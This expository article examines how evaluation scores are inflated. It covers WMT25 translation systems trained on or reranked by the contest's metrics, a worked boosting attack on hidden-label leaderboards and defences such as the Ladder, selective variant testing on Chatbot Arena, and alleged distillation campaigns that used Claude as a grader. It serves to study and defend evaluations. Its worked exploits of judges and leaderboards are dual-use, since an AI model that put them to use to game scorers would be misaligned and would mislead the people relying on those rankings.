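Entrants could download four of the five scorers, which gave them more than black-box access, and could pay to query the fifth, GPT-4.1. The contest's main track limited models to 20 billion parameters and required open weights, but its rules did not forbid training on the metrics. The organisers supplied scores from an earlier version of CometKiwi to help teams filter their training data.

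Many teams took advantage of this and openly described their methods, which Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a seven-billion-parameter model, was trained using GRPO with rewards from XCOMET-XXL, a larger relative of one of the contest's metrics, and from an LLM judge that used the contest's grading method with a different model, DeepSeek V3. Google Translate's entry, GemTrans, also used reinforcement learning with rewards based on translation metrics.

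Other teams used metrics to choose between finished translations. Eleven used *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, in which a system generates many candidate translations, scores each one against the others as if they were references, and keeps the one with the highest average. Kaze-MT used best-of-n selection, generating 512 candidates with unmodified Qwen 2.5 models and selecting one using three scorers that need no reference. Teams can do this on the test texts themselves, because they can score their candidates before submitting.

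In August, the organisers, Kocmi and colleagues, had warned that optimising for the metrics could produce "artificially inflated scores", and said that the human ranking would replace their metric-based one. They had combined several kinds of scorer to reduce the bias, but acknowledged that the trained metrics tend to agree with one another and that some teams had already used the LLM-judge method as a reward.

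### From five metrics to one rank

AutoRank first puts the metrics on a common scale:

scaled score = (system's score − median score) / (best score − 25th-percentile score)

It averages a system's five scaled scores, then rescales the averages so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets a score equal to the number of systems. Here is the calculation for Shy-hunyuan-MT and Gemini 2.5 Pro from English to Japanese, using the published scores. MetricX counts errors, so a score closer to zero is better.

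| Metric | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Scaled, Shy | Scaled, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.687 | 0.672 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| MetricX-24 | −5.5 | −5.7 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| XCOMET-XL | 0.592 | 0.550 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Command A as judge | 82.2 | 83.2 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 89.6 | 91.2 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Average | | | 0.49 | 0.41 |

Both LLM judges scored Gemini higher, but Shy-hunyuan-MT's lead on the three trained metrics was large enough to put it ahead overall, with an AutoRank of 1.0 to Gemini's 2.4 on a scale that ran to 43. Its lead was largest on XCOMET-XL, the metric most closely related to its training reward.

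### What the human annotators found

For the human ranking, annotators marked the errors in each translation and then gave it a score from 0 to 100. For two language pairs, English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, a related method calculated the score from the errors instead. The organisers reported a range of ranks for each system to show which differences were too small to be reliable.

These eight systems had the best AutoRank for English-to-Japanese translation, according to the slightly revised values in the final report. The human ranking includes the professional human translation, which came first.

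| System | Use of metrics or reranking | AutoRank | Human score | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | Training rewards | 1.0 | 79.9 | 8–12 |
| In2x | Minimum Bayes risk | 2.3 | 77.8 | 9–16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Added by the organisers | 2.5 | 85.8 | 2–4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Added by the organisers | 2.9 | 83.7 | 5–6 |
| Wenyiil | Minimum Bayes risk and quality estimates | 3.0 | 84.4 | 3–6 |
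| KIKIS | Reranking by a language model | 3.2 | 76.2 | 13–16 |
| Algharb | GRPO and minimum Bayes risk | 3.3 | 85.7 | 2–6 |
| CommandA-WMT | Minimum Bayes risk with MetricX | 3.7 | 82.2 | 7 |

The two systems at the top of the automatic ranking placed much lower in the human one. But Algharb and Wenyiil, which also used reranking, did about as well as Gemini, so these methods don't always lead to a drop in rank. The Japanese results are noisier than most because the 40 annotators agreed only weakly (a correlation of 0.28).

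Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first by AutoRank in 15 of the 16 language pairs with human evaluation. By average human score, excluding human translations, it ranked first in only one of those 15, and its median rank was fourth. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of the 16 pairs. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that Shy-hunyuan-MT's training rewards may explain the discrepancy.

The scores from individual metrics support that explanation. In nine pairs, from English to Egyptian Arabic, Czech, Estonian, Icelandic, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Serbian, every trained metric in use scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher than Gemini, while GPT-4.1 scored Gemini higher. Human raters also scored Gemini higher in every pair except Korean, where Shy-hunyuan-MT led, but the differences in Italian and Korean were too small to be reliable.

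Command A agreed with the trained metrics in only three of the nine pairs, those for Estonian, Icelandic and Serbian. Kocmi and colleagues list the same three languages, and no others in the evaluation, as outside its official support. A judge may therefore be easier to mislead in a language it handles less well, although three cases are too few to be sure.

This pattern is consistent with a policy that learned weaknesses shared by the trained metrics, including two metrics that were not in its reward. It doesn't prove that explanation, because the contest had no version of Shy-hunyuan-MT without the metric training. GPT-4.1 may also have its own bias toward Gemini's translations. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the best entry in the main track for 10 language pairs, and from English to Chinese it had a higher human score than Gemini, at 88.2 to 83.8.

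Kaze-MT had a similar drop in rank without any training. In Japanese-to-Chinese translation, it ranked fourth by AutoRank but ninth among the machine systems by human score, with several competitors close to it.

AutoRank also affected which systems people judged. The organisers could afford human evaluation for about 18 systems per language pair, so they chose the eight main-track systems with the best AutoRank, then filled the remaining places with the next best from either track. AutoRank stayed the official result for the other systems. A team that raised its metric scores could therefore take a place from a better system, and the human ranking would not show this because the better system would not be in it.

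### Comparing systems with their starting models

Checking whether a higher metric score reflects better translations requires human scores for the same model with and without the optimisation. WMT happens to provide some of these because the organisers also entered several of the models that teams had started from.

To build GemTrans, its team fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 on synthetic translations, then applied reinforcement learning with metric-based rewards. Annotators judged GemTrans and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 in five language pairs. In the table, a lower AutoRank and a higher human score are better.

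| Language pair | AutoRank, Gemma → GemTrans | Human score, Gemma → GemTrans | Human rank ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to Ukrainian | 5.0 → 4.4 | 88.6 → 90.2 | Overlap |
| Czech to German | 7.2 → 6.3 | 82.0 → 82.6 | Overlap |
| English to Czech | 9.2 → 5.1 | 75.6 → 73.2 | Overlap |
| English to Estonian | 7.6 → 5.1 | 45.9 → 51.7 | Separate |
| English to Russian | 8.9 → 5.1 | 61.7 → 62.5 | Overlap |

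AutoRank improved in all five pairs, but people saw a clear improvement only in Estonian. The fine-tuning may account for some or all of that gain. But the comparison is possible only where Gemma was already good enough to be selected for human evaluation, so it may miss languages where the training helped more. The GemTrans team had also found that the mix of rewards could make translations more literal or more creative. They submitted the creative version, hoping people would prefer it, though they knew it might be less accurate.

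CommandA-WMT had larger gains and a much larger loss. It started from Command A, a model made by Cohere, where the contest's lead author, Tom Kocmi, works. The team used direct preference optimisation, step-by-step reasoning and minimum Bayes risk decoding with 20 candidates and a MetricX model. Annotators judged it alongside the original Command A in eight language pairs. Its AutoRank was better than the original's in all eight, while its human ranking was clearly better in three, about the same in three and clearly worse in two.

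Its human score rose from 76.4 to 82.6 for English to Czech but fell from 74.0 to 34.6 for English to Egyptian Arabic. The organisers note that systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, and that metrics not given the intended language are likely to miss this. Some unmodified models had human scores below 4 in the same language pair, so metric training is not the only cause of low scores. But Command A itself had done well, so something in the changes made its translations much worse, even though the automatic ranking showed an improvement.

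The mismatch between automatic and human scores was even clearer for Laniqo's English-to-Italian system, which was built on the nine-billion-parameter EuroLLM. Its team fine-tuned the model on synthetic data and selected among candidate translations by estimated quality. The system had the highest XCOMET-XL score for that language pair and a better AutoRank than the original EuroLLM (7.6 against 15.2). Yet human evaluators scored it lower than the original (53.4 against 56.6), and it finished in the bottom group. The original may also have been at a disadvantage, because the organisers used a generic prompt instead of the one it was trained for.

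The gains from optimising for a metric therefore came with higher human scores in some languages, but with unchanged or lower ones in others. Every team changed several things at once, so these comparisons can't isolate the metric's effect. They do show that a large rise in the automatic ranking didn't reliably predict a better human score. CommandA-WMT's AutoRank improved by 5.2 places in Czech and 4.5 in Egyptian Arabic, but its human score rose by 6 points in Czech and fell by 39 in Egyptian Arabic.

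## What a published total gives away

The translation contest's metrics were open to every team. An organiser can instead keep the scorer private and publish only an aggregate score for each submission. A developer then gets one number for perhaps a thousand answers, which is almost useless for training methods such as GRPO that compare different answers to the same prompt.

Developers can usually submit more than once. *Adaptive querying* means choosing each new submission based on earlier scores. It can lead to *adaptive overfitting*, in which a submission fits chance features of one test sample and scores higher there than it would on fresh questions. Most of the theory comes from competitions on sites such as Kaggle, where teams predict hidden labels and a public leaderboard shows each submission's accuracy.

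### Why ordinary confidence intervals fail

A test is a sample of the questions an organiser could have asked, so every score includes some luck. The standard error measures the typical size of that luck. For someone who guesses yes or no at random, the standard error is √(0.25 / n), or 0.79 percentage points on 4,000 questions. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.5 points on either side of the score.

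With many submissions, the margin has to be wider, because one of them is likely to be unusually lucky. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from the standard bound for k submissions:

chance that any score is off by more than ε ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

For 1,001 submissions on 4,000 questions, this chance falls to 5% at ε = 0.036, so all the scores are probably within 3.6 points of their true values. A million submissions would raise this margin only to 4.7 points.

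The bound holds only if the team wrote its submissions without any information about the hidden answers. Once a team uses a score to adjust its next submission, that submission depends on those answers. The bound then has to cover every submission the team might have made if the scores had been different. If the last submission depends on whether each of 1,000 earlier scores was above or below half, there are up to 2^1000 possibilities, and the same formula allows an error of about 30 points.

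### Scoring 65% with random guesses

Blum and Hardt describe a "boosting attack" that exploits this gap. Here is a version with 1,000 submissions and 4,000 hidden yes/no labels.

The team fills each of 1,000 submissions with random guesses. The scores differ from 50% by an average of 0.8 standard errors, or 0.63 percentage points. When a submission scores below 50%, the team reverses all its answers, which turns 49.4% into 50.6%. The 1,000 lists are then right 50.63% of the time on average. The team takes a majority vote across them on every question and submits the result.

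On each question, the expected number of correct votes is 506.3 out of 1,000, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.25), or 15.8. The halfway mark of 500 is therefore 6.3 / 15.8 = 0.40 standard deviations below the mean, and a normally distributed count falls above that point 65.5% of the time. The final submission scores about 65.5%, almost 20 standard errors above its true accuracy. The team has learned nothing about the subject, so its answers to new questions would still be right only half the time.

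In general, the majority vote scores approximately

Φ(0.8 · √(k / n))

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. This table uses 4,000 questions:

| Random submissions | Best single submission | Majority vote | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.2% | 51.6% | 50% |
| 100 | 52.0% | 55.0% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 65.5% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 78.8% | 50% |

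Blum and Hardt's version discards the lists that score below half instead of reversing them. A majority vote of the remaining 500 or so lists scores about 61%. Their theorem gives only the order of the false gain, √(k/n). Zheng's *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) reverses the low-scoring lists. On 1,000 labels, its score rose from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions, close to the 79% that the formula predicts.

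Chatbot leaderboards don't take lists of yes/no answers, but a team that knows the prompts and has two prepared answers to each could use totals in a similar way to estimate which answers the judge prefers. The attack would be much harder for a team that has to submit a whole model and never sees the prompts, because it can't set its answers one by one. A milder form of the problem remains whenever a team keeps the changes that raised its total and drops the others.

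### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish less. Their algorithm, the Ladder, uses a fixed margin and works like this:

1. The organiser privately computes the score of a new submission.
2. If it beats the team's published best by more than the margin, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, the organiser repeats the old published score.

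With a margin of one percentage point, a series of submissions might go as follows:

| Submission | Actual score | Score needed for an update | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3 | Any | 70 |
| 2 | 70.8 | Above 71 | 70 |
| 3 | 71.2 | Above 71 | 71 |
| 4 | 66.0 | Above 72 | 71 |
| 5 | 71.9 | Above 72 | 71 |
| 6 | 72.4 | Above 72 | 72 |

The fourth submission was much worse than the third, and the fifth was slightly better than the third, but the team sees the same score after both. The boosting attack relies on seeing small differences like the one between the third and fifth submissions.

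The proof that the Ladder works relies on counting the possible histories of feedback. With a margin of one point out of 100, the published score can rise only about 100 times, however often the team submits, so the history is a short list of which submissions raised the score and to what value. There are few enough such lists for the standard bound to cover every submission the team might have made.

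The guarantee concerns the *leaderboard error*, which is the largest gap at any time between the published score and the true score of the team's best submission so far. With scores between 0 and 1, n test questions, k submissions and a suitable margin, it is at most of the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

If the organiser publishes every score in full, the error can grow as √(k/n) for k submissions and n test examples, so a method whose error depends on k only through log k is a large improvement. No method can reduce the error below the order of √(log k / n), even when teams fix all their submissions in advance.

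The Ladder achieves this by not estimating the scores of submissions that fail to improve. Earlier work had shown that, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm can accurately score every submission when more than about n² are chosen adaptively.

The guarantee is weak for small tests. Zheng calculates that a precision of 0.1 requires about 1,000 questions and a precision of 0.01 about a million. The higher-scoring of two teams is probably better only if their published scores differ by more than twice the precision. With 1,000 questions, that is a gap of 20 percentage points, far larger than the differences most leaderboards report. These worst-case figures assume a team that is trying hard to mislead the leaderboard.

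Blum and Hardt also give a "parameter-free" version that sets its own margin. It requires an improvement of about one standard error, calculated from the question-by-question differences between the new submission and the previous best. In a boosting attack on 4,000 labels, its published score rose no more than the luck of the best random submission would explain. They also reran 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality through it, and only a few places in the top ten changed.

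That contest had shown little overfitting in the first place. Blum and Hardt suggest one reason repeated submissions often do less harm than the theory allows. A team that uses the leaderboard only to check whether its latest model clearly beats its previous best is in effect applying the Ladder to itself.

### Attacks on the Ladder

When a submission does improve, the Ladder still publishes a score close to the actual one. *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to exploit this on small test sets, which are common in medical contests. The attack builds a predictor one variable at a time. In each round, the last jump in the published score identifies a variable that happens to fit the hidden sample.

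The simulation used 120 cases, divided about equally between training, the public leaderboard and final scoring. None of the 1,000 variables had any connection with the outcome, so a predictor that didn't exploit the leaderboard should have had an error of about 1. After ten rounds and nearly 10,000 submissions, the attack had reduced the error on the Ladder's leaderboard to about 0.4.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues propose a variant called LadderBoot, which uses *bootstrapping*. The organiser draws random samples from the test results, with repeats allowed, and publishes the average score across those samples instead of the actual score. The average of ten samples was noisy enough to hide the jumps, but the average of 100 or 1,000 was too precise. An attacker could still submit the same predictor many times and average the noise away, so the researchers also recommend capping submissions or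 rejecting duplicates.

Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, adds random noise to both the comparison with the previous best and the published score. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this lowers the upper bound on the error from the order of n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4), where n is the number of questions. Halving the bound then takes 5.7 times as many questions instead of eight times. At the theoretical limit of n^(−1/2), it would take four times as many. Hardt also proves that a method can't improve on n^(−1/3) if the score it publishes at each update is always very close to the sample score.

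In Hardt's simulations, noise three times as large as the standard error of a random guess's score mostly neutralised the majority-vote attack. With 4,000 labels, that is about 2.4 percentage points. If two honest teams were one percentage point apart and the organiser added this much noise to each score, the worse team would rank higher about 38% of the time.

### What rounding and submission caps achieve

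Many competitions rely on simpler controls. When Blum and Hardt wrote their paper, Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places and limited how often teams could submit. Rounding helps only if its steps are large compared with the random variation that an attack uses. Blum and Hardt prove that, on a test with n questions, steps of 1/√n or smaller don't stop the boosting attack. With 4,000 questions, 1/√n is 1.6 percentage points, so rounding to the nearest whole percentage wouldn't stop it.

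Coarser rounding can work if the organiser also shows only each team's best score so far. Zheng notes that this combination is essentially the Ladder, with the rounding acting as the margin. It produces many ties, but Zheng shows that if the organiser hid the scores and published exact ranks instead, a team with two accounts could use the ranks to recover the hidden labels one at a time.

Capping submissions works more directly. In the boosting example, cutting submissions from 1,000 to 100 reduces the false gain from 15.5 points to 5.0. Using ten times as many questions has the same effect, because the gain depends only on the ratio of submissions to questions. But Chaibub Neto and colleagues warn that tight caps also stop honest teams from refining their models. They suggest that an organiser who now allows three submissions might safely allow 30 or 300 with the Ladder or LadderBoot.

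Both kinds of control assume that each team has one account. Zheng's error bound for the Ladder grows with the cube root of the number of accounts, so eight accounts double it. A team that opened a new account for every submission would see the rounded score of each one, and the Ladder would no longer protect the test.

### The best of 25 equal models

A team can get an inflated score without using any feedback to change a model. Suppose it has 25 equally good models, submits them all and publishes only the highest score. Each score is the same true value plus some luck. If the luck is drawn independently from a normal distribution, the published score will be on average 1.97 standard errors too high.

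Most of this bias comes from the first few models. It is 0.56 standard errors with two models, 1.54 with ten and only 2.25 with 50.

Models are rarely equally good, so part of the winner's lead is usually real, as in Gao and colleagues' formula for selecting answers.

The organiser can remove the part of the chosen model's score that came from luck by testing the model again on a second sample. If that sample is as large as the first, averaging the two scores cuts the bias in half, and using only the second score removes it.

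### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that this kind of selection distorted the rankings on Chatbot Arena. Arena scores come from human votes, so developers can't query a scoring model for rewards as they could with an LLM judge, but the statistics of picking the best of several scores are the same.

The study analyzed two million comparisons of 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. It found that the operator let some developers test several anonymous variants at once and publish only their preferred version's score. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before the release of its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. They found none from academic laboratories. The counts are approximate because they relied on anonymous models identifying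 themselves.

Singh and colleagues did not have those variants' scores, so they tested the effect with models from Cohere, where many of them work. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four models in between. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

If the intervals reported with these scores are 95% confidence intervals, the gap between the identical copies is only 1.1 standard errors. Arena, as the operator now calls itself, similarly noted in its reply that the intervals overlap. The gap is therefore ordinary luck, but a developer who selects the best score benefits from that luck. With this standard error of about 11 points, the best of 25 identical models would score about 22 points too high on average. The 38-point gap between the two larger models is about 2.2 standard errors,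 so it probably includes some real difference.

The study's simulation is less convincing. Singh and colleagues report in one place that testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. If the variants' scores are normally distributed, the first figure implies a standard deviation of 65 points and the second implies 27. Arena objected that the variance was arbitrary and that nothing about actual models could be inferred from it.

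Arena estimated the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. This is plausible, since a simple calculation for a model that wins half its comparisons gives a standard error of 6.3 points after 3,000 votes, and therefore a bias of 14 points for the best of 50. At these numbers of votes, luck alone adds perhaps 10 to 20 points, which is enough to pass several close competitors but far less than 100.

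A larger gain would have to come from real differences in how well the variants please voters. Arena considers that a benefit, because testing helps developers find their best model. It also says its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit variants if there was capacity, and that large laboratories test more because they build more. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since Cohere's models compete on Arena's leaderboard.

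Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data that developers get from the site, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. Prompts recur, so old ones help to predict new ones. Of the prompts they saw in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

One study measured the value of this data by fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter model on three mixtures and comparing each resulting model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard, using GPT-4o as the judge.

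| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly. Arena replied that Arena-Hard has 500 fixed prompts and an LLM judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. That is a fair objection to the claim about Chatbot Arena, but the LLM judge makes the experiment more relevant to leaderboards that use one. The training used no scores from GPT-4o, but the experiment still doesn't show whether answers to this kind of prompt got better or merely suited the judge.

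### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Its announcement, as quoted by a reader of the newsletter thezvi, gave a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the Llama 4 Maverick model. Meta had released a different version to the public.

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the operator, then called LMArena, said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The release version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a social-media post quoted in *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

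The rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, as heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, and Meta had labelled the model as experimental. Luck is unlikely to explain such a large difference in rank. People probably did prefer the experimental version's answers, in which case more votes would have confirmed its score. The main problem was that the score belonged to a model the public could not use.

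LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, has since changed its rules in stages. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, it planned to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived after release, but only for developers who had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, with additions from mid-2025, had no such marking. By September 2025, it was labelling every score based on pre-release votes "preliminary" until "enough fresh votes" had arrived, without saying how many that was (LMArena, 2025).

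Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its policy as of April 2026, addresses the Maverick problem more directly. A developer can have a score listed up to two weeks before a model's general release, but must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the policy, still allows several private variants and shares their results only with the developer. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every variant's score and to set a public limit on variants, such as three at a time, but the policy does neither. Fresh votes correct the winning variant's score for luck, but readers still can't see how many variants it beat.

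### Flaws that appear in every sample

All these methods protect a finite sample of questions or votes. When a model produces the scores, the error in a published score has a second part that they don't affect:

published score − quality = (score on this sample − average score on all possible prompts) + (average score on all possible prompts − quality)

The Ladder, added noise, submission caps and fresh samples all limit the first difference. The second difference comes from the scorer's own biases, such as a preference for long answers, and is the same on average whichever sample is used.

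Such a bias is also much easier to find than the hidden labels in the boosting attack. Suppose a judge gives long answers an extra half point out of ten, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 2. A developer submits two versions of a model that differ only in the length of their answers. On 1,000 prompts, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of about 0.09, so two submissions are enough to detect the half-point gain. The developer can then train the model to write longer answers without further feedback.

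The parameter-free Ladder would publish this gain, because it is several times larger than the margin. That would be correct by the Ladder's own definition of a model's true score, which is the average that the same scorer would give it on all possible prompts. The model would also score higher on a new set of prompts. In the translation contest, for example, the test texts were new to every team, but Shy-hunyuan-MT still ranked higher on the metrics than with human annotators in most languages.

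## Controls on who may query the scorer

Organisers who can't remove a scorer's biases can still make them harder to learn by limiting who may send it answers and what it returns. The table lists the main ways of granting access, from most open to most closed. Organisers can combine them.

| Access | What it denies a developer who wants to train | What it costs honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Public endpoint | Only the scorer's weights and gradients | Nothing |
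| Registered users with a quota | Large numbers of scores, if each developer has one account | Registration and slower evaluations |
| Scores without explanations | The judge's criteria and reasoning | A way to understand or dispute a score |
| Coarse or delayed scores | Small differences between answers, or quick feedback | Precision or time |
| Tests run only by the evaluator | Scores for answers the developer chose | A way to check a model before entering it, or to examine the scorer |

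### Public endpoints

A public endpoint like NVIDIA's gives a developer everything GRPO needs, but it also lets outsiders test the scorer for biases and report what they find to its operator.

Some organisers can't restrict access to their scorer because another company runs it. For example, Arena-Hard-V2 uses GPT-4.1 as its judge, and OpenAI decides who may query GPT-4.1 and how often. The organiser can keep its grading instructions private, but a developer can write similar ones and send them to the same model. Stricter controls work fully only if the organiser hosts the scorer.

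### What a quota prevents

Suppose each registered user can get 1,000 scores a day. This is how long a developer would need to collect as many scores as some published experiments used:

| Purpose | Scores | 1 account | 100 accounts | 3,500 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small surrogate | 2,000 | 2 days | Under a day | Under a day |
| Large surrogate | 164,000 | 164 days | 2 days | Under a day |
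| GRPO on live scores, low estimate | 1.2 million | 3.4 years | 12 days | Under a day |
| GRPO on live scores, high estimate | 9.8 million | 27 years | 98 days | 3 days |

The last three rows use figures from Liu, Yu and colleagues, and for their longest runs the high estimate is more likely than the low one. With a single account, the quota makes GRPO on live scores impractical. The quota delays a large surrogate by more than five months, and by then the operator may have replaced the scorer. It hardly affects a small surrogate, but nobody has shown that a policy trained on a small surrogate would do well.

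All these times are inversely proportional to the number of accounts, so a quota is only as effective as the operator's identity checks. The figure of 3,500 accounts in the last column comes from *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a campaign it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba. At the campaign's peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts sent Claude nearly 3 million requests a day. That is less than about 860 per account, so the average account would have stayed within a daily quota of 1,000.

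A quota of 1,000 queries a day slows honest users. A team that wants to evaluate 20 versions of its model on 1,000 prompts would need 20 days. Han and Kim's check of LLM judges, which used 4,000 comparisons in both orders, would take eight days for each judge. An operator can grant larger quotas to researchers on request, but then has to verify who they are and what they plan to do.

### Anthropic's account of DeepSeek

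One prominent allegation is that a developer used another company's model as a scorer. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) without permission. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account.

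Anthropic attributed over 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek. It listed three targets: reasoning on a range of tasks, rewording politically sensitive requests, and grading answers against rubrics, which "made Claude function as a reward model for reinforcement learning". Anthropic didn't say how many were for grading.

Anthropic made the attribution itself, based on network addresses, request metadata and payment patterns that its post describes but doesn't publish. Anthropic says industry partners corroborated some of its findings. It also competes with the accused companies and used the findings to argue for limits on chip exports, a policy it already supported. The case suggests that a large developer found a rival's model useful as a source of rewards, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek trained for a ranking, because the case concerns a general language model and not a leaderboard's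 scorer.

Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the open Olmo 3 models, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that 150,000 samples is "only scratching the surface" and would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. He thinks it very unlikely that the grading fed a live reinforcement-learning run, because the access was spread over so many accounts.

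The published experiments support Lambert's view on live training, because even the relatively small GRPO run by Rezaei and colleagues used nearly seven times DeepSeek's total of 150,000 exchanges. But if most of DeepSeek's exchanges were for grading, they could have supported a DPO run or a surrogate on roughly the scale of those in the earlier experiments. A few thousand grading exchanges would have been enough only for a rough copy of the scorer.

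Volumes have since grown. In its September report, Anthropic attributes 12.1 million exchanges over 14 days in July to DeepSeek. That is more than the high estimate for a full GRPO run, although the purpose of the exchanges was to extract Claude's reasoning. The report also says that Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, used Claude to judge model outputs and to score and filter training data, and that Xiaomi used Claude to judge the quality of some answers. Again, Anthropic gives no separate count for grading.

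Three US security agencies made similar accusations in September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The capabilities they say DeepSeek extracted don't include grading. Some of the document's details are also hard to accept as written. For example, it lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 months after R1 came out.

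*Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reported that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot did not reply when CNN asked for comment on the February accusations. China's Ministry of Commerce did respond to the US agencies, calling their claims groundless and describing distillation as a common practice that US companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw a lack of evidence for US claims about that model, but neither they nor the ministry addressed the grading.

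### Telling training from honest use

A single request for a score looks the same whether the sender is training a model or evaluating one. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) therefore treats detection as traffic monitoring, since weak signs in individual queries can add up over many requests. Anthropic looks for large volumes of requests on a few narrow topics, repetitive prompts and coordination between accounts. The US agencies' warning signs include round-the-clock use without idle periods and new subscriptions that reach their maximum immediately, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

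Training a policy directly on a scorer should be fairly easy to detect. A GRPO run submits 8 or 16 answers to every prompt for days, while an evaluation usually submits one answer per prompt and then stops. Collecting labels to train a surrogate looks much more like an evaluation, because the answers can come from any mixture of models. Detection is therefore weakest against the surrogate method, which also needs relatively few queries.

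False alarms limit how strict an operator can be. Suppose 10 of a scorer's 10,000 users are training on it, and a detector catches nine of them but also flags 1% of the honest users. It will flag about 109 accounts, of which about 100 belong to honest users. If the operator banned all of them, most of the people banned would be honest users flagged for heavy use.

Identity checks reduce the number of accounts that one developer can hold. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the routes it says people had exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts. It now asks some users to prove their identity when it sees signs of abuse, and bans those who don't. Where possible, it traces suspicious accounts to one organisation and acts against them together. It also shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers, and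 this sharing can reveal a campaign spread over several services.

A leaderboard may find it easier to control who queries its scorer than a company with a mass-market product would. It has far fewer legitimate users, most of them known companies or universities, and could give one quota to each organisation instead of each account. This would disadvantage independent developers, who may have no institution to vouch for them.

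No technical defence is reliable in every case. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against several ways of copying a language model and found that their effectiveness varied with the attack.

### Terms of use

An operator can also forbid training against the scorer in its contract with users. Most leading providers of proprietary models, including Anthropic, explicitly ban distillation by outsiders, according to Liu's report for CNN. Lambert writes that their terms have long banned it for "competitive purposes".

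It is unclear whether a ban on distillation covers training on scores. Training a surrogate to imitate the judge's scores fits the usual meaning of distillation. In GRPO, however, the score only determines which of the policy's own answers become more likely, and the policy never learns to reproduce anything the judge wrote, so a developer could argue that this is a different activity. Anthropic seems to take the broader view, because it listed grading among the targets of a distillation campaign.

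Anthropic has enforced its terms by blocking requests and banning accounts. But it also accused the companies of using fraudulent accounts and breaking its regional restrictions, so these cases don't show how it would treat a paying customer whose only breach was training on scores. Lambert says no provider has acted against smaller model builders, although academics and developers of open models used to worry about it.

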